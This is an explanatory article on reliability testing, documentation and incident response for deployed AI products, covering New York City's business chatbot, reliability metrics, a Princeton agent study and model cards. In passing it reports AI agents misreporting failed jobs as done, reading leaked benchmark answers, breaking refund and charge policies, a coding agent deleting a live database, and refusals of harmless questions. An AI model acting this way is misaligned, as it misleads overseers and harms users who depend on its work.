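# Documentation and incident response for deployed AI products: what reliability in production requires

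## What separates a working demonstration from a product people can depend on?

An AI product is reliable to the degree that it does its task repeatedly, across the ordinary variation in how people use it, and fails only in foreseeable and limited ways. This depends partly on engineering and partly on documentation and incident response. Documentation records what a product is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. Incident response means noticing a fault, containing it, repairing it and explaining it afterwards. Both practices come from older branches of software engineering, and both are harder for products built on language models (networks trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). A chatbot that New York City ran from 2023 to 2026 illustrates most of the reasons.

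### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about rules and regulations. In March 2024 reporters published answers that would have led a business to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the chatbot wrote that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *New York City’s AI chatbot* that it also wrote that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it told customers.

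The *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The *system* is the model together with everything around it that the user meets: instructions, tools, filters, servers and interface. One part of the system, the *harness*, is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and controls what information is retained. In a chatbot meant to answer from official documents, the harness looks up the relevant pages and adds them to the model's context. In this case, Microsoft, whose Azure AI service powered the chatbot, was a *provider*, an organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it. The city was the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a supplied system in its own service.

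Users interact with the whole system, and its parts can contradict each other. After the first reports, the city strengthened the warning on the chatbot's page, telling visitors not to treat answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

An *incident* is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or fails to provide the service it should, so that someone must respond. The AI Incident Database's *New York City small business owners* page lists one involving the city's chatbot under the date 29 March 2024. After an incident, a deployer can withdraw the product or return it to an earlier version, which is called a *rollback*. The city left the chatbot online, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the questions it would take. Mayor Eric Adams argued that new technology matures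 by letting users find the problems. He had a point, since no test anticipates everything users do. But users can find these problems only if they recognise wrong answers, and a shopkeeper who asks whether she can legally refuse cash does so because she doesn't know.

After an incident, a well-run organisation writes a *postmortem* that explains what happened, why, and what will change. For New York City's chatbot, the closest equivalent was the City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which came from outside the agency in charge, 21 months after the first reports. The auditors still got inconsistent answers from the chatbot, and the agency's own review found that it had not answered 23 of 48 questions it should have handled. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at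 around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In October, Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that the city had drafted a rule requiring companies to disclose automated customer service, offer a human instead, and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

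### One good run and every run

The auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, and it replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer, which is the one a recorded demonstration would have shown. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

A demonstration can make a product look more reliable than it is, because its makers choose the questions, phrase them in ways they know work, and can repeat a run until it comes out well. Users ask their own questions in their own words and have to take whatever result they get.

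Two metrics, pass@k and pass^k, quantify the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so pass@5 is 99.8%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, so pass^5 is 16.8%. A presenter who can pick the best of five attempts will almost always have a success to show, but a customer who relies on the same system five times will usually see at least one failure.

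Which figure matters depends on whether the user can tell which attempts succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a coding tool five times and keep a version that passes. A customer asking about a refund can't check the answers this way. For this reason, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k for *agents*, systems in which a model takes actions through tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency. Neither fully measures reliability, for which researchers have proposed as many as twelve separate metrics.

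The arithmetic above assumes that every task is equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. If a system always succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always fails at the other 30%, its average success rate is still 70%, but so are pass@5 and pass^5, because repeating a task never changes the outcome.

Current models fall between these cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task twenty times. They judged success by the final state of the company's simulated records rather than by the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance of success, well under one task in a thousand would have succeeded all twenty times. Its failures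 therefore cluster in particular tasks, and a deployer who identifies those tasks can send them to a person. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is harder to plan around because it completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. For the 78% in between, nobody can say beforehand whether the next run will succeed.

A reliable success rate needs to be based on many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting a single success rate, often from only one run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success in every observed run does not establish a true success rate of 100%. For example, a system that fails one time in ten will still complete twenty runs without a failure about 12% of the time.

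Small samples also make pass^k itself unstable, and ten runs are too few to measure pass^8. The usual estimate takes the n observed runs and computes the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to eight successes in ten runs and gets a pass^8 of 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight is free of failures. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would complete eight independent runs in a row 16.8% of the time.

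### How errors add up over a long task

Errors also compound within a single run if it has many steps. An agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors and no way of repairing them, has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that a task can be about ln(s)/ln(p) steps long before the chance of success drops to a given level s, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps, so an improvement that hardly shows on a short test makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

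The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues showed that it may not. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the conversation, the less accurate the model's later answers became. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did not show this effect.

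Checking for errors and recovering from them makes long tasks more reliable. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a check after each step catches nine in ten wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. Each caught error triggers one new attempt with the same 99% success rate. The error rate per step then drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to roughly 90%.

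That gain depends on the second attempt not repeating the first one's error. A model that got a step wrong because a document was ambiguous may well misread the document again. If every retry repeats the error, the success rate stays at 37%, though the check still lets the system stop and call a person instead of handing over a bad result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) therefore divides the task into single steps, corrects errors at each step, and discards any output whose form suggests a higher risk of errors, especially correlated ones. Few office tasks can be divided into single steps as cleanly as the task in that paper.

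Correlation between errors can also help. If 95% of runs are flawless and the other 5% go wrong at one step in five, accuracy per step averages 99%, but 95% of 100-step runs finish without an error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Repeated runs may also be correlated, because they may share a prompt template or stored data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes comparing observed pass@k and pass^k with the values that independence would predict and, if the gap is large, inspecting the runs before counting them as separate evidence.

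*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined error recovery in 95 failed runs of systems made up of several cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some runs changed course, but none fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. A language model annotated the runs. For 88 of them, the researchers compared the step where the model placed the origin of the error with the step human reviewers had marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The researchers report no comparable human check of the model's other judgements, including those about ignored evidence. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often recovery fails.

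### Service targets and error budgets

If some failures are inevitable, someone has to decide how many are acceptable. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) popularised what is now the standard method in software operations. A team picks something it can measure, such as the share of requests that get a correct response within one second, and sets a target for it, say 99.9% over a month. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, which allows 1,000 failures in a million requests. While some of the budget is left, the team may keep releasing changes, each of which carries risk. Once failures have used it up, the team holds back new features and works on repairs. Because the rule is set in advance, those who want to ship and those who want stability don't have to argue about it after every bad week.

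A performance limit doesn't constrain an operator who can reclassify the product after measuring it. New York City policy required public-facing applications to respond in under three seconds on average, and in under five seconds 90% of the time. In the city's own tests, the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load. The agency replied that this was a "complex" transaction, which was allowed an average of 30 seconds. The New York City Comptroller answered that opening a chat window is a simple transaction.

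Correctness is harder to budget for than speed because someone must first decide what counts as a failure. The agency said its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors found that it had divided by the number of prompts in its records instead of the number of questions asked. Using the number of questions asked, they put accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%. The agency had also left out responses it classed as having "room for improvement". Against a 95% target, the agency's figure would have put the service within its error budget, while the auditors' lowest figure would have meant three times the permitted number of errors.

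### What surrounds the model, and what is new

Much of what goes wrong in deployed AI products lies outside the model, and engineers knew this well before chatbots. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, described machine-learning code as a small fraction of a real machine-learning system, surrounded by far more software for collecting and checking data and for serving and monitoring results. They also warned that the parts are entangled, so changing any input can alter the behaviour of the whole system.

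The harness now makes up a good share of that surrounding system, and it can cause failures itself. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding script then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, human reviewers had earlier blamed an agent other than the one the filter had stopped.

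A language model's output can vary from run to run even when the input is the same, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. Conventional programs are easier to test because they usually return the same output for the same input, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow unless somebody changes something.

A wrong answer also raises no error message. Monitoring software can count crashes, but a false statement about the minimum wage reaches the user in the same form as a true one, and the server logs a success. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, sometimes with the agent reporting that the job was done. Older machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, could also be silently wrong, but a spam filter chooses between two labels, and its operators can check them against users' corrections. There is no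 fixed list of answers to check a chatbot's against.

A product can change while its model stays the same. A new *system prompt* (the standing instructions a provider places before every conversation) can alter every answer, and so can a revised harness or updated documents. The New York auditors noted that the city kept updating the data behind its chatbot, and said this might be one reason its responses were inconsistent. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions, data and harness that was tested, and a team that changes any of them has to run the test again.

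## How reliable are current AI systems, and how is that measured?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study of 15 models by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), uses twelve metrics to measure reliability. Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think it is too early to apply that definition to agents. Nobody can list in advance all the requests, web pages and tools an agent will encounter, and it is unclear whether an agent that gets the right result by breaking a rule has failed.

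The researchers instead measure four properties drawn from the safety standards of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking. *Consistency* means repeated runs of the same task give similar results. *Robustness* means performance holds up when the wording, data format or tools change. *Predictability* means an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. *Safety*, in the study's narrow sense, means failures do little damage.

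### How the Princeton study tested agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The study tested each model as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow the airline's policies. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, the official solution to some of the faulty tasks was to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling.

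The researchers ran each task five times without changing anything. Where the provider allowed it, they set the model's temperature to zero, which turns off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Any remaining differences came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. They then ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, with reformatted data, and with faults injected into 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

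Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists several faults in the test harness that the team repaired before the final version. The folder an agent could open for a GAIA question also held the answer, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Both faults could make agents look better than they were. A missing software component made agents look worse because every task with an Excel file failed.

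### Consistency across repeated runs

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each and succeeds in 5, 4 and 2 of the runs. Its accuracy is 11 out of 15, or 73%. The tasks' outcome consistency scores are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.47. Each task has ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 10, 6 and 1 of those pairs, so the estimated pass^2 is 17/30, or 0.57.

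The first public version of the study used a different formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results. That formula would have scored this agent at 0.33 and treated four successes in five as no more consistent than two in five. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the team corrected it.

A task that fails every time also counts as perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku both have the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, but Gemini answered 79.2% of questions correctly and Haiku, the weakest model in the study, answered 12.9%. A chatbot that gave every shopkeeper the same illegal advice would score 1. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy or alongside pass^k, which counts only successes.

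The metric also isn't fully independent of accuracy, although the researchers designed it to be. An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², so one that fails 87% of the time gets at least 0.55 even if its few successes are random. At 50% accuracy the minimum is 0. Agents with middling accuracy can therefore score lowest, which makes it hard to compare them with agents that nearly always fail or succeed.

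Three more metrics describe how an agent reached its result. One compares how often the agent used each type of action, such as a web search or a file edit, from run to run. Another compares the order of those actions by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. The third, *resource consistency*, measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs. Agents mostly chose similar actions in each run but took them in different orders, and on GAIA their use of computing resources varied widely.

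An agent that takes different steps to the same right answer may do no harm. A customer doesn't care whether it looked up the booking or the fare rules first. Order matters more to someone who has to audit the agent's work or undo part of it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the two metrics for the consistency of actions and their order where flexibility is welcome, but this choice affects how much progress the scores show. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, the combined consistency score on GAIA rises from 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.75 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months later. Without those two metrics, the gain would be 0.08 instead of 0.05, because the newer model's outcomes are more consistent, but the order of its actions is slightly less so.

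### Changes in wording, data and tools

Each of the three robustness metrics is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. For *fault robustness*, the altered conditions are injected timeouts, server errors and garbled responses. For *environment robustness*, they are changes that don't affect meaning, such as a renamed data field or a time written as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". For *prompt robustness*, they are reworded instructions.

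Most models scored close to 1 for faults, but the test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of injected faults reach the agent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed that code, agents saw an error in about 2% of their calls, and scores near 1 are weak evidence of how an agent copes with a lasting outage.

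Wording made more difference. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, meaning its accuracy fell from 79% to about 70% when the same questions were reworded this way. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that misreads a research question can start an entirely different search.

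Some rewording changed more than style. One of the paper's example questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning. Making a question easier in this way can hide a model's sensitivity to wording, while losing a detail would exaggerate it. The study filtered out very short versions, but length is a poor guide to whether a version kept the original meaning.

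### What an agent's confidence is worth

*Calibration* compares stated confidence with actual success. The researchers sorted tasks into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, a_b is the share of the group that succeeded, and c_b is the group's average confidence. An agent that is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level, scores 1.

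*Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, and guessing would give about 0.5. The *Brier score* reflects both properties:

Brier score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence for task i, and y_i is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. (Statisticians usually leave out the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.)

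An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for picking out errors. Suppose agents A and B both succeed at 70% of their tasks. A always reports 70% confidence, while B reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. A has perfect calibration and B scores only 0.875, but only B's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The Brier score sensibly ranks B higher, at 0.97 to A's 0.79.

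Newer models are better calibrated, but their discrimination has improved much less evenly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence scores matched its overall success rate more closely but were less useful for identifying which answers were likely to be wrong.

Even the better calibration can be a side effect of higher accuracy. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2% of the GAIA questions correctly and had a calibration of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.80, almost exactly what it would have received by always reporting 100% confidence. But the best calibration on GAIA was 0.97, from another recent model with 68.5% accuracy, so that model's confidence must have followed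 its real success rate.

All of these scores rely on the agent's own report after the task. Other methods exist, such as having a separate model judge the work. The researchers chose self-reports because any user of a commercial model can ask for them, while users usually can't access the internal signals that might give better estimates.

### Broken rules and their severity

The two safety metrics cover how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are. *Compliance* is the share of tasks without a violation. For *harm severity*, a judge model rates violations as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The metric takes the worst violation in each offending task, averages the weights and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means milder violations. The two combine as

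safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

which is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average weight. On Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, the model has a compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity of 0.40. It broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

At that rate, an airline with a thousand customers a day would have its agent break a rule with 64 of them. The most common violations in the study were wrong charges and refunds. The most recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. However, the judge was GPT-4o, and the researchers acknowledge that using a language model as a judge raises its own reliability concerns.

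Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster, such as the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database in 2025. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate reason to hold back a release.

### Two years of progress

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The table shows results for seven of the 15 models on the τ-bench airline tasks, in order of release. The figures come from the Google page, the GPT-5.5 page, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

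| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
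| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The study's main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Across both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The newer model failed about three quarters less often, and its reliability score was about half as far from a perfect 1. Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, but its gain looks larger when measured as a reduction in the shortfall than as a difference between the two scores.

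The equal weights are also a choice, and they can make a poor agent look better than it is, so a buyer who looks only at the overall score could easily pick the wrong product. Claude 3 Haiku completed only a fifth of the airline tasks and broke a rule in 64% of them, yet its overall score of 0.70 is almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Its consistent failures raised its consistency score, and it had little accuracy to lose when conditions changed. On GAIA, one model with 25.7% accuracy scored 0.82 overall, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.2%.

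Results from two benchmarks are limited evidence about AI agents in general. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's overall reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, and its consistency as 0.84 and 0.61, respectively. The difference between the benchmarks is larger than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results.

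Some differences in the table come from very few tasks. The τ-bench figures for the two GPT models fit three runs per task better than the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each would make 130, and no whole number of successes in 130 rounds to 79.5%. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency means that five tasks had mixed results, compared with six for GPT-5.2, so the apparent improvement is a difference of one task.

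Errors in a benchmark can distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration score was 0.56 on the original 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 verified tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is their answer to a more basic objection, that a capable enough model will also be reliable. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the study includes no GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models.

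### Easy questions, sixteen answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including these newer ones, on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and asked each question six times. The models had no tools and no system prompt.

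The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers used six answers per question to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest at 18.6%. Yet nearly every model could answer at least one question in almost any group.

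Small differences between models on a single attempt became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Some of that gap came from Claude refusing harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. A refusal helps a user who needs an answer no more than a mistake does, so it makes sense to count both as failures.

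Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came from a few questions that it got wrong every time. Claude Opus 5's errors on the business tasks described earlier also clustered. Averaged over all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Reliability also depends on settings that a deployer controls. When GPT-6.2 Astra ran on a low reasoning setting, which reduces the intermediate work before an answer, its single-try accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but the share of groups with 16 correct answers fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that chose the cheaper setting after a quick accuracy test would miss most of this loss of reliability.

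The percentages don't predict how often a chatbot fails in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier test group had got wrong, so the exam overrepresents weak spots. It also relies heavily on images, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of groups on text alone, compared with 64% to 89% with images.

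It is also unclear whether people would do better. Human raters using only pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final exam, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers didn't ask people the same question repeatedly or test them on the variants. The exam therefore shows that models are inconsistent on simple tasks, but not that they are less consistent than people.

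The newest models also give some support to the view that reliability rises with capability. Single-try accuracy rose from 85.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and the share of groups in which all 16 answers were right rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. Consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%, but accuracy on longer work, such as those business tasks, is further from 100%.

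### Assisting a person and replacing the check

How reliable a product needs to be depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes before they take effect. A programmer reads and tests a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so a bad one usually wastes only a few minutes. When a customer-service agent issues refunds by itself, nobody is there to stop a wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues think this difference explains why coding assistants spread so widely while they were still unreliable. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

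Suppose an agent that succeeds 90% of the time handles 1,000 requests. If a person checks every result and catches 90% of the errors, 10 errors reach customers instead of 100. To do as well without the check, the agent would have to cut its failure rate from 10% to 1%.

These figures depend on the person paying attention and being able to recognise a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output too readily, as one reason people may overestimate an agent. The problem could get worse as agents improve, since a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to keep looking. Checking the agent's work also has to take less work than doing the job by hand, or the agent saves nothing.

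A company could save work by checking only the results the agent is least sure of, but this depends more on discrimination than on calibration. If a person checks the less confident half of the 1,000 results, about 50 errors remain in the unchecked half when the confidence ratings are no better than chance, and none remain when the ratings separate successes from failures perfectly. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance at this, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own failures. For most of the models tested, a company would have to choose which results to check some other way, such as by the type of request or the amount of money involved.

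Some products shouldn't aim for high scores on every metric. A brainstorming tool is better if it offers different ideas each time, while a payment system should treat identical cases identically. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, but don't specify what those scores should be.

Showing that an agent can work unsupervised takes far more testing than a benchmark provides. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests, a company needs about 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. Those runs also have to resemble real customers' requests, so repeating 26 airline tasks 115 times each would not be enough.

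## What should model cards and system cards tell users, and how much do they tell them?

Few companies can run thousands of realistic tests before choosing a model, so most start with the provider's documentation. The best-known format is the *model card*, a structured document describing one model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages.

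Users had been finding serious faults that the documentation didn't mention. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women, a disparity that can't be seen from a single accuracy figure for all faces. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with car crash tests. Engineers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

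Mitchell and colleagues propose a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended use section lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind and the uses it excludes. The idea of listing excluded uses came from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A deployer can enforce that limit in the harness by counting tokens and rejecting shorter texts. A warning against "high-risk uses" would leave the deployer to guess which uses are excluded.

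"Factors" are things that might change performance, such as who the users are, what camera took a picture, or how good the light was. The card should give results for each factor separately and for combinations of them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it couldn't have discriminated against Black women. But it hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for its factories.

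The model card format gives providers considerable discretion over what they disclose. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might be unable to describe its training data and didn't ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

### A card for an invented customer-service model

Suppose a provider sells ParcelReply 2.1, a model that answers online shoppers' questions about deliveries and refunds. For each of the nine sections, the table gives invented details and a decision that the section would help a retailer considering the model to make.

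| Section | Entry | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, released 1 October 2026, replaces 2.0; contact address for faults | Whether tests of an earlier version still apply |
| Intended use | Delivery and refund questions, answered from the retailer's own policies. Excluded: product-safety advice, issuing payments | Whether to buy it, and which requests the harness must block |
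| Factors | Language (English or Spanish) and type of request | Whether the breakdown fits the retailer's customers |
| Metrics | Share of requests resolved correctly on the first attempt, and on all of five attempts | Whether the measure matches what customers need |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 requests to two clothing shops, spring 2026 | Whether the shops resemble the retailer's own |
| Training data | Chats from 14 retailers, none later than 2025 | Whether the model could have seen the test requests in training |
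| Quantitative analyses | 92% on the first attempt, 81% on all five | Which requests to send to staff |
| Ethical considerations | Customers may mention illness or debt | How long to keep chats, and who may read them |
| Caveats | Untested on chats of more than ten messages and on contradictory policies | What the retailer must test for itself |

The model answered 92% of the 1,000 requests correctly on the first attempt and 81% correctly on all five attempts. In the other 110 requests that it got right the first time, it got at least one of the next four attempts wrong. A retailer that tried each of those 110 requests once would have seen no errors.

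The breakdown of first attempts is more useful still:

| | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 576 of 600 (96%) | 138 of 150 (92%) | 714 of 750 (95%) |
| Refund requests | 176 of 200 (88%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 206 of 250 (82%) |
| All requests | 752 of 800 (94%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |

The lowest success rate is 84% when results are split by language alone and 82% when they are split by type of request. Only splitting them by both shows that the model fails two in five Spanish refund requests. These make up 5% of the requests and a quarter of the failures, so a retailer with similar customers could remove a quarter of its failures by sending these requests to a person. The sample includes only fifty of them, so the true success rate might be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Even 72% would be far below the next-worst result, so sending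 them to a person would still make sense.

The retailer has to enforce the exclusions itself, for example by giving the model no tool for issuing payments and by passing every message about an injury to staff. A written exclusion doesn't prevent the excluded use, as New York City found with the warning on its chatbot's page.

### Datasheets, system cards and evaluation reports

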